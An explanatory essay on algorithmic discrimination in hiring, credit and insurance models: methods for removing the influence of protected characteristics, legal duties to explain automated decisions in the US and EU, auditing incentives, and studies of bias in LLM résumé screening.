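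A formula in Lindholm and colleagues' paper shows why averaging out the group differs from leaving it out. A model without the group in effect averages over the groups, weighting each by how likely someone with the same inputs is to belong to it. A northerner has a 90% chance of being in A, so the score is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.77, as in the table for the model that used only the neighbourhood. Averaging out uses the same weights for everybody, wherever they live. Insurers can do this with any kind of model by calculating each customer's price once for every group and averaging the results with those weights. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) defines a discrimination-free price this way.

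The method does not always remove the gap between groups. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), a law review article, applies it to a model that predicts which defendants will miss a court date. In the article's invented set of 50 Black and 50 white defendants, 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have a criminal record.

| Treatment of race | Average risk, white | Average risk, Black |
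|---|---|---|
| Model uses each defendant's race | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Model leaves race out | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Model averages race out | 0.37 | 0.64 |

In the model without race, a criminal record adds 70.7 percentage points to the predicted risk. When the developer includes race in training, the record adds 54.1 points, so the other 16.6 came from the record acting as a proxy for race. Averaging removes those points and the direct effect of race. The remaining gap of 27 points exists because a larger share of the Black defendants have records. This gap is acceptable under the accuracy version if the records are true, whereas the equality version would require examining why the groups' records differ.

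### What averaging assumes

Averaging works in the hiring example because the managers discriminated only by group. Suppose they had instead hired 80% of applicants from the north and 50% from the south, regardless of group, because they thought of the south as B's part of town. Training would give the neighbourhood a weight of 0.30 and the group a weight of zero, so averaging out the group would change nothing. With a cutoff of 0.6, 90% of A and 10% of B would pass, the same as with the model that leaves the group out.

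Past discrimination can also affect an input before the company receives it. If employers have underpaid one group, a bank that uses salary in its loan decisions will still disadvantage that group, even after averaging out race. Grabowicz and colleagues suggest correcting the salary first, by estimating what each applicant would earn without the effect of race, and then averaging out race in the loan decision. This requires data on applicants' skills and a judgment about which differences in pay are unfair.

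As *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* presents it, Pope and Sydnor's method also assumes that each input has the same effect in every group. Ho and Xiang describe an imaginary technology company where this is false. Minority students felt alienated in computer science classes and took fewer optional courses, so the number of courses is a weak predictor of their job performance, though it is informative for other applicants. Suppose each course adds 4 points to the predicted performance of majority applicants and none to that of minority applicants. If the groups are the same size, averaging gives everyone 2 points per course. That is too little for the majority and still penalises capable minority applicants who took few courses. A model that used each applicant's group could apply the right weight for that group.

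Missing inputs cause a different error. If the job involves driving and the company did not record who has a licence, the model may attribute the effect of having a licence to group membership, and averaging will then remove a relevant difference. Grabowicz and colleagues also warn about inputs that the outcome has influenced. Suppose an employer sent all its employees from group A on a training course, but only the best performers from group B. Among people who took the course, those from B would do better on average, and a model with the course as an input could give weight to group membership even if membership had no effect on performance.

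The algorithm must also be able to separate the effect of the group from the effects of its proxies. In the hiring example, it can do so only because 50 members of A live in the south and 50 members of B live in the north. If all of A lived in the north and all of B in the south, the algorithm could not determine from the data whether the managers had objected to the group or to the address.

Even when all these conditions hold, averaging may not put the scores at the right level. If the managers judged A fairly and B too harshly, everyone should score 0.80. Averaging gives 0.65, and it would give 0.74 if 80% of applicants belonged to A. With a cutoff of 0.7, nobody would pass at 0.65 and everybody would pass at 0.74. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* allows weights other than the groups' actual shares if there is a social justification for them,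 so the developer also has to choose the weights.

### Cofone's paradox

*Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* (Cofone, 2019) describes the legal difficulty with all these corrections as a paradox, because a decision-maker must ignore a protected characteristic to avoid direct discrimination but consider it to avoid indirect discrimination.

Cofone proposes changing the training data to resemble what applicants' records would have looked like without structural inequality. A model trained on the altered data does not need the protected characteristic to make decisions, but whoever alters the data must know which group each applicant belongs to. They must also estimate what would have happened without the inequality, which nobody has observed. This is fairly easy in the hiring company's case, because the applicants were equally qualified and would presumably have been hired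 at equal rates. It is much harder to estimate how many people from each group would have become engineers if their schools had been equally good.

Ho and Xiang answer the paradox by limiting the correction to discrimination that an organisation can trace to itself. They draw on US cases on government contracts, where courts have allowed a public body to favour minority-owned firms if it has strong evidence of past discrimination and designs the remedy to fit that discrimination. To measure discrimination, such a body typically compares the share of qualified firms that minorities own with their share of its contracts. Ho and Xiang would have developers measure bias in the same way and make the correction no larger than the harm.

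For example, the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions system that gave minority applicants 20 extra points out of 150. Under Ho and Xiang's approach, the university could have supported the 20 points by showing that its preference for the children of graduates had put minority applicants at a 20-point disadvantage. The hiring company could similarly justify removing the 30-point difference that its managers created.

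This answer suits the accuracy version better than the equality version. A bank with accurate records has no discrimination of its own to correct, even if other people's discrimination made one group poorer. Ho and Xiang concede that their approach may protect minorities too little. A public agency that trained a hiring model on a technology company's data would struggle to show that it was responsible for that company's bias. An organisation with no evidence of its own past discrimination might also have to leave a new model uncorrected, even if pre-launch tests revealed a problem. Ho and Xiang warned in 2020 that the courts could become stricter and rule out this approach altogether.

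### Objections to correction

Corrections can make a person's result depend on their group, and separate cutoffs do so openly. Such adjustments do not always favour the disadvantaged group. Starr (2023) describes how the National Football League's concussion settlement compared each retired player's cognitive test results with the normal range for players of the same race. Because Black players had lower average scores, results that counted as impairment in a white player could count as normal in a Black player. Black players therefore needed more serious impairments to qualify for payments of hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. A lawsuit by two players revealed the practice in 2020, and the parties agreed on a new system the following year.

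*Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, replies that there are many ways to take race into account when designing a model, and that not all of them discriminate against white people. Averaging out supports this reply, since two applicants who differ only in their group get the same score. Members of A score 0.65 instead of the 0.80 they got under the model that used the group, and some may lose a place as a result. But they would be losing an advantage that the bias of the company's managers had given them.

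The choice of target is harder to defend. Anyone who adopts the equality version has to decide how large a gap is acceptable and which differences between people count as relevant, and statistics cannot settle either question. Wachter and colleagues respond that bias-preserving measures also involve a choice, because they treat past decisions as the standard. This is a good answer to anyone who uses managers' old ratings as labels. It is less persuasive for a lender with accurate repayment records, because repayment is clearly connected to the purpose of a loan.

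Collecting the data creates a privacy risk, because a file that lists applicants' race or sexual orientation can leak or reach a prejudiced manager. Xiang reports that developers rarely have such data outside fields where the law requires it, partly because they fear that holding it will increase their liability. In a survey she cites, 70% of practitioners said tools for auditing without individuals' characteristics would be at least very useful. A company could instead predict people's race from their other data, but *Balanced Filtering via Disclosure-Controlled Proxies* (2023) questions whether an accurate "race predictor" is acceptable in decisions that are supposed to ignore race.

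Another approach is to disguise each person's answer, and *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* adapts the averaging method to disguised data. For example, a company could have applicants state their group through software that reports the true group 80% of the time and the other group 20%. No single answer would reveal anyone's group for certain. In the hiring example, people reported as A would have a hiring rate of 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 74%, and people reported as B a rate of 56%. The company knows how often the software misreports, so it can divide the 18-point difference by 0.6 to recover the true gap of 30 points. It would need about three times as many applicants to measure the gap as precisely as with undisguised answers.

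## Explanations as the safeguard, or tests of outcomes instead

Many lawyers would rely on the people a company turns down to find bias in its model. If those people learn the real reasons for the decision, they can recognise an unlawful reason and challenge it. Critics reply that discrimination means treating some people worse than others, so a letter explaining one person's rejection will rarely reveal it. They would rather have someone with access to the whole system compare how it treats different groups.

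### The duty to give reasons for refusing credit

An applicant who lost 15 points at St George's for a foreign name could not have objected without knowing about the points. This is the main argument for a duty to give reasons. The duty may also change what companies do beforehand, because a lender that would have to write "you live in the south" in a refusal letter may reconsider whether it needs to know the applicant's neighbourhood.

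In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants a written statement of reasons. Under Regulation B, the statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" (quoted in WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*). According to Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022), a lender may not simply say that the applicant missed the qualifying score or fell short of the lender's internal standards.

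The CFPB has published two circulars on how this duty applies to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders must give accurate and specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms if the listed reasons do not match the real ones. The law firm Covington objected in *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) that the second circular went beyond the law and that the public had no say in it.

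The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency said it now issues guidance only when doing so is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, updated on April 2, 2026, still lists both circulars as withdrawn and shows no active guidance on giving reasons for decisions made with complex models.

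The duty remains, because it comes from the act and the regulation. The National Consumer Law Center's summary of the notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), points out that the CFPB did not dispute the content of any of the documents. A court could therefore still decide that the duty to give "specific" reasons applies however complicated the model is. But a lender that sends vague letters has less to fear from the CFPB, which said it would not prioritise action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance.

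### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court interpreted this right on February 27, 2025. In that case, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient.

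An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by neither giving the customer this information nor adequately explaining why it could not. When the customer tried to enforce the ruling, another court was unsure what the company had to disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. It may be appropriate to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the customer how much different data would have changed the result.

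The words "actually applied" could matter for lenders that explain a complicated model with a simpler imitation of it. If the imitation relies on income where the real model relies on postcode, the customer does not learn how the lender used the data.

A company also cannot refuse an explanation just by calling its model a trade secret. It must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice held that national law may not set a general rule denying access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

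### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in recruitment and credit scoring. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

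Under the act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 would start to apply on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the act's main rules for high-risk systems. Article 86 depends on the definition of those systems, so postponing that definition could delay the right in practice even if the article's own date stayed the same.

Ljupcho Grozdanovski, a legal scholar at the University of Liège, argued in 2025 that rejected job applicants may find it easier to meet the conditions and get information under Article 86 than under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 concerns decisions made solely by automated means, whereas Article 86 can also cover decisions by a recruiter who relies on a model's ranking. An applicant may want to know both how the model produced the ranking and why the recruiter accepted it.

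Neither article guarantees disclosure, as Grozdanovski stresses. An applicant who suspects discrimination may need an explanation to find evidence of it, but must first meet the conditions for getting one. The Commission has also withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability that would have provided another way to get evidence.

Grozdanovski uses a 2020 case about police facial recognition in Wales to show how discrimination claims can lack evidence. The Court of Appeal considered scientific findings that such software can misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities more often, but nobody presented concrete evidence that this system had discriminated. An explanation of one match would hardly have helped, because the concern was error rates across groups.

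### Why an explanation may not prove discrimination

European discrimination law makes it easier to start a claim by requiring only a prima facie case, meaning facts from which a court can presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that it did not discriminate. Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, examine whether post-hoc explanations, which a separate method such as SHAP derives from a finished model, can provide such a case.

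They conclude that the methods cannot guarantee this. A claimant must show that one group fared worse than another, but El-Sharif (2022) explains in a summary of the paper that the methods are not designed to compare outcomes between groups. In the hiring example, a rejected southerner cannot tell from "neighbourhood: −0.12" how many people in each group passed.

They also object that the explanations may be wrong. Many methods only approximate the model, and some incorrectly assume that its inputs are unrelated. LIME, which tests random variations of a person's data, can give different explanations of the same decision. An employer therefore cannot prove that race played no part by pointing to an explanation that omits it. Babic and Cohen (2023) call such methods "insincere-by-design" because the methods construct their explanations after the fact.

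These objections are weaker when an explanation shows direct discrimination. If changing only an applicant's sex reverses the model's decision, the result is not an approximation, and it provides the comparison the law requires. A proxy is harder to expose this way because its effect on a group depends on how common it is in that group.

Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, in *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (2025), are more hopeful about explanations. They imagine a technology company that gives a rejected applicant three reasons: less than three years' industry experience, attendance at an all-female college, and no experience with Java. Attendance at the college is plainly a proxy for sex, and they argue that the explanation could support a prima facie case of discrimination.

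In a second example, a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's oldest account is only ten years old, she has four credit cards, and she has no real estate loan. Having no real estate loan can also be a proxy for sex, since discrimination has left women with less property. The applicant would notice this only if she already knew that women own less property.

Fahimi and colleagues call the hiring bias socio-technical, because the model misrepresents women's suitability, and think the company should repair the model. They call the loan bias societal, because the model accurately reflects an unequal distribution of property, which the bank cannot fix by changing the model. This distinction is close to the one between false and accurate records, and it helps decide who should act on an explanation.

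However, the explanation does not show which category applies. Fahimi and colleagues concede that the hiring model could also be seen as accurately reflecting an unequal labour market, and that the choice of category depends on what one takes reality to be. They propose adding artificial CVs so that the data contain equal numbers of men and women, but this would work only if the added women's CVs had fair labels. They also treat the bank's use of real estate loans as lawful because the loans indicate financial reliability, but a court applying the law on indirect discrimination could still ask whether the bank needed to use them.

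The same accurate finding can support opposite policies. Fahimi and colleagues describe an algorithm designed for Austria's public employment service to predict job seekers' chances of finding work. It gave negative weights to being female, having care responsibilities and being a citizen of a non-European country. People with a chance below 25% were to get no support from the service. The same weights could have been used to justify giving these people more help. Paola Lopez, whose classification of biases Fahimi and colleagues adapt, therefore sees such models as a possible way to diagnose inequality.

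People also need money, time and legal knowledge to act on an explanation. Fahimi and colleagues suggest that people share their explanations with civil society organisations, some of which already collect cases of algorithmic discrimination. This could partly overcome Vale and colleagues' objection. An organisation that received letters from many rejected applicants, along with their group and address, might notice that the neighbourhood kept appearing and that most of the applicants were in B, but it would still need to know who had passed.

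### Keeping the records and testing the model

*Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that discrimination can be easier to prove when a model makes the decision than when a person does. A manager who prefers men may lie about it or not realise it, and nobody can rerun the manager's decision with a different applicant. An auditor can examine a model's data and test how it responds to different inputs, although reading its code would not reveal everything it will do.

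Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "screener", an algorithm that scores applicants, from the "trainer", the algorithm that builds the screener from past data. Most discussions of transparency concern the screener, but people make many of the decisive choices when they set up the trainer. They choose the outcome to predict, the inputs to provide and the past cases to learn from. The trainer's objective is written down, whereas a court has to guess what a human recruiter was looking for.

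An auditor can use these records to trace a gap to its source, which may be the choice of outcome, the choice of inputs, a screener that predicts the outcome badly, or group differences that existed before anyone applied. Kleinberg and colleagues regard finding the source as the central problem of discrimination law, since the law determines which sources count as discrimination.

The hiring company's auditor could first replace the managers' decisions with the results of a fair work test and retrain the model. All the applicants are equally qualified, so they would get the same score and the gap would disappear. The auditor could then restore the managers' decisions and remove neighbourhood from the model's inputs instead. Everyone would score 0.65, so the gap would disappear again. The gap arises only when the biased labels and the proxy occur together, so these experiments can't determine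 how much of it is due to each.

The argument depends on records that companies do not always keep. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and make it available for examination and experiments. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. A company that updates its model each month and deletes the old version could not show how it treated someone last year.

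*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, by Yunsieg Kim and Jacob Eisler, applies a similar argument to disparate impact in US law. A worker must usually identify the particular practice that caused a gap. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women could not sue together because thousands of managers had made their own decisions about pay and promotion. A model used for every applicant is much easier to identify. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an age discrimination case, a federal court called the company's AI recommendation system a "unified policy" and in 2025 gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group claim.

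Kim and Eisler also argue that a model's complexity need not prevent a claim. A worker can show a gap by running the model on many applicants and comparing the results, without knowing how it works. The employer then has to defend the model, which may be difficult if its own engineers cannot explain it. The Office of Legal Counsel's reading of the law would reduce this advantage by making the employer's defence much easier.

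Kim and Eisler probably overstate how clean the evidence is. They say that algorithms are always consistent, and that even language models with some randomness produce stable patterns across many cases. But a single comparison can mislead if a model is as unstable as the résumé rankers that Seshadri and colleagues tested. Averaging over many résumés can reveal a pattern, though a rejected applicant may still not know whether that pattern decided their own case.

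An auditor also has to choose whom to compare. If the hiring company's auditor compares A and B within each neighbourhood, the gap is zero, because this comparison treats neighbourhood, the proxy, as a legitimate difference between applicants. Comparing equally qualified applicants reveals the full gap.

*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of the second kind. It measures "unjustified" gaps between similarly qualified people, whether or not the decision-maker intended them or considered group membership. It also applies to human decisions, so an employer could compare a model with the managers it replaced. But it requires reliable data on who is qualified, which the managers' ratings would not provide.

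### The incentive not to look

If a company tests its model and finds a large gap between groups, or a feature attribution shows that neighbourhood decided the results, rejected applicants could use that evidence against the company. If the company then keeps the model, they can argue that it knew about the problem. A company that never runs these tests has no such report to hand over, and rejected applicants see only their own results.

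A law that focuses on intent can make this worse, because an ignored audit report might count as evidence of intent. In federal credit law, the CFPB has made it less risky for lenders to find an unintended gap, but has also reduced the pressure on them to look for one. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that even before the new rule took effect, the bureau had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

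One reply is to protect companies that test themselves. In 1996 Congress gave lenders a limited right to keep the results of a self-test out of court if they correct any likely violations it reveals. The right covers tests that create new information, such as sending trained people to pose as borrowers, but not analysis of the lender's existing application files, which is how a lender would normally compare approval rates. Running invented applicants through a model may be closer to the protected kind of test.

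The CFPB offered a weaker incentive in a 2020 bulletin, which says it may treat companies more favourably if they assess themselves, report violations, repair the harm and cooperate. Morgan Lewis lists the bulletin as still active. However, leniency from a regulator does not prevent private lawsuits. Full protection from lawsuits encourages companies to look for violations, but it can keep the best evidence from the people they harmed.

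Another reply is to make testing compulsory, so that a company cannot avoid the evidence by choosing not to look. The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa has proposed mandatory audits of automated hiring systems. Kim and Eisler object that her proposal assumes someone has already detected discrimination. This objection seems mistaken, because a routine audit would not require prior suspicion.

Kim and Eisler themselves propose that employers, lenders and landlords report their algorithms' results for each protected group. American employers already report the race and sex of their workforces, but not of the people a model rejects. California requires risk assessments for some automated systems, and the EU's AI Act requires some systems to be assessed for their effects on fundamental rights before they are used. Neither requires companies to report regularly how different groups fared. Such reports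 would need data on protected characteristics, which EU law allows companies to use for detecting bias only under certain conditions. The reports could still mislead if they omitted the pool of applicants or combined different routes to selection, as the admission figures at St George's did.

Kim and Eisler's second proposal would give regulators a right to a company's aggregate results. The company would not have to disclose its source code, which should reduce disputes about trade secrets. The right would not help much if the regulator had decided, as the CFPB has, not to pursue gaps without evidence of intent.

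Their third proposal would let outsiders test models with invented applicants. Since 1982, US courts have allowed people who pose as home seekers to sue over discrimination they encounter, and Kim and Eisler would extend this to tests of algorithms. Outsiders would not risk producing evidence against themselves. But testers who sent the hiring company pairs of applications that differed only in group membership would find no discrimination, because the model does not use group membership. They would have to invent applicants who live where members of A and B really live.

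## Does leaving the characteristic out remove the bias?

The dispute over whether a model should use protected characteristics is partly factual. People who would leave them out expect the model to apply one standard to everyone, while people who would use them expect a model without them to reintroduce them through proxies. Experiments since 2017 mostly support the expectation about proxies when the past decisions were discriminatory. But using the characteristics can also do harm, and much depends on whether the errors are in the labels or in the inputs.

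### How influence moves to other inputs

Grabowicz and colleagues describe an imaginary loan officer who sets interest rates by salary and race. Salary is unrelated to race, but postcode has a correlation of r with it. A model trained on the officer's rates, with race as an input, gives postcode no weight. If the developer removes race, the model gives postcode r times the weight that race had. This has the same form as redlining, the practice of denying loans to people in areas where ethnic minorities live. The gap between the groups shrinks to r² times its former size, as in the hiring example, where 64% of the gap remained.

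Grabowicz and colleagues then generated artificial records in two ways. In one set, they made past decisions depend on the protected characteristic as well as on two permitted inputs, so the labels were false by design. When they left the characteristic out of training, the first permitted input gained influence as its correlation with the characteristic rose. Averaging the characteristic out kept that influence steady.

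In the other set, nobody had discriminated. The decisions depended on a single permitted input, which had a correlation of 0.5 with the protected characteristic. Leaving the characteristic out does no harm here, because it had no effect on the decisions that could shift to other inputs. Several standard corrections did harm, however. Some gave weight to an irrelevant input because it was associated with the characteristic, and others, including reweighing, used the characteristic to offset a difference that may have been legitimate.

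The researchers also used three public datasets, on reoffending, credit risk and income. They made the racial bias in the reoffending data worse by deleting 500 records of Black defendants who had not reoffended, so that dataset was also partly distorted by design. Most of the other corrections left smaller gaps between groups than averaging out did, but they were less accurate, and they either used the characteristic or changed the influence of inputs associated with it. Accuracy here means agreement with the records, so if the records are biased, a method can lose accuracy by removing some of that bias.

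### Corrections that use the characteristic only in training

Some developers try to satisfy both sides by using the characteristic in training but not in the finished model. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) examined how this affects individuals.

The first experiment used 2,000 invented job applicants. Past hiring had depended only on experience, so the records were accurate. Men had 11 years of experience on average and women had 5. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. A correction of this kind nearly equalised the hiring rates of men and women by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years' experience lost the job because their hair was short, while several long-haired men with less experience got it.

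The second test used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. The faculty had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so Lipton and colleagues added bias by changing 25% of the women's admissions to rejections. They then trained a model without sex as an input. The other inputs predicted sex only a little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.59. AUC is the chance that a prediction ranks a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

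Even so, the model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The altered records would give about 75%, so leaving sex out appears to have removed none of the gap. Part of the gap may have another cause, but the researchers do not report how a model trained on the original decisions would have treated women.

The training-only correction raised the figure to at most 77.6%. It turned 43 admissions into rejections, and five of those applicants were women whose other details resembled men's. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) explains that the correction favoured applicants in fields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in fields such as machine learning. A woman who applied to work on machine learning could therefore be rejected because of the correction, even though it was meant to help women.

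Separate cutoffs for men and women reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and about 100% if accuracy fell by less than 1%. Lipton and colleagues prove more generally that, for any given pair of selection rates, separate cutoffs are at least as accurate as a model that cannot use the characteristic, because they select the highest-scoring people in each group. The proof assumes that the scores are right and measures accuracy against the labels.

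They repeated the comparison on five public datasets without altering the records. Each figure below is one group's rate of positive outcomes or predictions as a percentage of the other group's, so 100% means equal rates.

| Outcome and characteristic | Records | Characteristic left out | Used only in training | Separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, sex | 36% | 31% | 29% | 53% |
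| Response to marketing, marital status | 72% | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default, sex | 86% | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee leaves, marital status | 65% | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer leaves, marital status | 60% | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The models without the characteristic had wider gaps than the records in two cases and narrower gaps in two. Some of the weak results for the training-only correction come from the particular method used, which only approximates its target. On the credit card data, the correction also lowered accuracy from 82% to 74%.

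### Inputs that mean different things in different groups

A model can treat a group unfairly even when every label is correct, if an input is less reliable for that group. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a company that predicts future sales from past sales and managers' ratings. The ratings are informative for men, but the managers give every woman the lowest rating. Without sex as an input, the model must treat a low rating the same way for everyone, so it underestimates women's future sales. If sex is added as an input, the model can learn to ignore women's ratings.

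In their second example, Black and white residents of a city commit crimes at the same rate, but half the arrests of Black residents are false. Suppose white residents average one arrest and Black residents two, and each genuine arrest adds 10 points to the risk of missing a court date. The correct addition therefore averages 10 points for both groups. A model that ignores race must use one weight for all arrests. If that weight is 7 points, the model adds 7 for the average white resident and 14 for the average Black resident.

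Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, applied this reasoning to college admissions. They used a nationally representative sample of American teenagers to predict college grades, then simulated admissions with and without race in the model. With race included, a college could admit a substantially larger share of Black students while keeping average grades the same. They conclude that concern for fairness should change how a college uses its predictions, for example through separate cutoffs, but not the predictions themselves.

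This conclusion depends on the grades being a sound label. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a university where a hostile climate lowers women's grades. A model given applicants' sex would predict those lower grades for women who apply later. The simulation ranks Black and white applicants in separate lists, so its result reflects both better prediction and a choice about how many students to take from each list.

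A later admissions study, *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024), tested how stable such rankings are by training models repeatedly on random resamples of the same data and checking how far each applicant's rank moved. Removing race made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants. But the rankings were already unstable, and under any policy at most 9% of applicants were consistently in the top 20%.

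The clearest test on real data comes from medicine. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, of whom 69.1% were Black. They predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. The outcome data, drawn from cancer registries, death records and follow-up surveys, were fairly reliable. Family history, one of the inputs, was less reliable. Black participants were more likely not to know whether a close relative had had the disease (7.2%, compared with 4.4% of White participants) and less likely to report a case (5.9%, compared with 8.4%), although they had higher cancer rates themselves.

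A reported family history was associated with 1.74 times the odds of cancer among White participants, but with no detectable difference among Black participants. The model without race applied the same odds ratio, 1.26, to everyone, and it underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Adding race, and letting the weight of family history vary by race, improved calibration for both groups. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the share who were Black rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. The AUC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

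Poor records of family history probably explain little of the change in who counted as high-risk. In the new model, the odds for Black participants without a reported history were 38% higher than for similar White participants. Even if one in ten of these Black participants had an unrecorded family history that multiplied their odds by 1.8, the group's average odds would be only about 8% higher. The rest of the gap must have other causes, and Zink and colleagues mention differences in screening, access to care and environment. Race improved the predictions partly by standing in for conditions that the data did not measure.

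Including race can also make a medical estimate worse. A standard formula for kidney function used to raise the result for Black patients by about 16%, on the conjecture that they had more muscle. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that the adjustment made their kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants.

The hiring company would have the same problem if it put group membership back into its model. The model's inputs are reliable, but its labels are the managers' decisions, so it would learn to score every member of B at 0.50. A protected characteristic helps a model correct for unreliable inputs when the labels are sound, but helps it copy the discrimination when they are biased.

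### Measuring how much an input reveals

Developers who leave the characteristic out usually also look for proxies to remove. Lenders often judge each input and check its correlation with race or sex, and some keep green, yellow and red lists. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a more precise test and a way to keep part of what a proxy contributes. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

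The test divides an input's values into regions, such as ten equal bands of income, and finds the region with the highest share of people from a given group. A measure that averages over all the values can miss such a region. In one simulation, 1% of people had a trait, and about 92% of the people with it belonged to a group that made up 20% of the population. The trait's correlation with the group was only 0.19, because the trait doesn't help predict group membership for the other 99% of people.

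A fixed limit on the share would treat groups differently. To reach 95%, a group that makes up half the population has to be 19 times as common in the region as non-members are, relative to their numbers. A group that makes up 3% has to be 614 times as common. Sharma therefore fixes this ratio, called B, and calculates the limit for each group:

T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the whole population and T is the share at which the input counts as a proxy. In the hiring example π is 0.5, and 90% of the people in the north belong to A, which gives a B of 9. If the company sets B at 19, as Sharma does in the simulations, T is 0.95 and the neighbourhood passes the test, but if it sets B at 3, T is 0.75 and the neighbourhood fails. The neighbourhood carried most of the managers' bias into the model, so a company could choose a limit that lets a harmful proxy pass. Sharma leaves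 the choice of B to the company and suggests comparing inputs with ones that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores.

Lenders often do not know applicants' race and estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates make the groups look more mixed than they are. In Sharma's example, a region where one group's true share is 95% appears to have a share of 86%, so the lender has to lower the limit to avoid missing it.

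Sharma's second method adjusts a proxy instead of deleting it. A separate model calculates a correction for each person from the other inputs and adds it to the proxy's value. The developer trains this model to lower the highest group share in any region while keeping the corrections small. The developer needs data on race for the training but not for later decisions.

The method was tried on 2018 census survey data from California to predict who earned more than $50,000. The data were ordinary survey answers with no known bias added. People in the census category "some other race" made up about 12% of the sample but at least 29% of those without a high school diploma, so education counted as a proxy at a B of 3.

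| Version of the education input | Highest group share | Gain in AUC over removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.294 | 0.0102 |
| Small adjustment | 0.240 | 0.0091 |
| Medium adjustment | 0.161 | 0.0079 |
| Large adjustment | 0.140 | 0.0052 |
| Random noise added | 0.195 | −0.0003 |
| Removed | 0.114 | 0 |

The medium adjustment removed most of the concentration and kept 77% of what education added to the prediction. In simulations where the proxy was highly predictive, adjusted proxies kept 68% to 90%.

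These experiments measure accuracy and how much single inputs reveal about a person's group, but not whether the gap in predictions between groups became smaller. Taken together, the inputs contain as much information about race as before, because the correction is calculated from inputs that the final model also receives. A flexible enough model could work out the correction, subtract it and recover the original value. Sharma acknowledges that several inputs can jointly reveal a group when none does so alone, and would rely on tests for disparate impact to catch this.

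### Removing race and sex inside a language model

A language model that reads a whole résumé has no separate input for race that an employer could delete. The employer can instead remove names or tell the model to ignore race and sex. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested both approaches and a third that changes the model's internal calculations. They used résumé audits, so they needed no past hiring records.

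The researchers tried four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. These worked in simple prompts, where the four open models tested showed racial gaps in interview rates of less than about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gaps across the study's settings reached 12 points, and all favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

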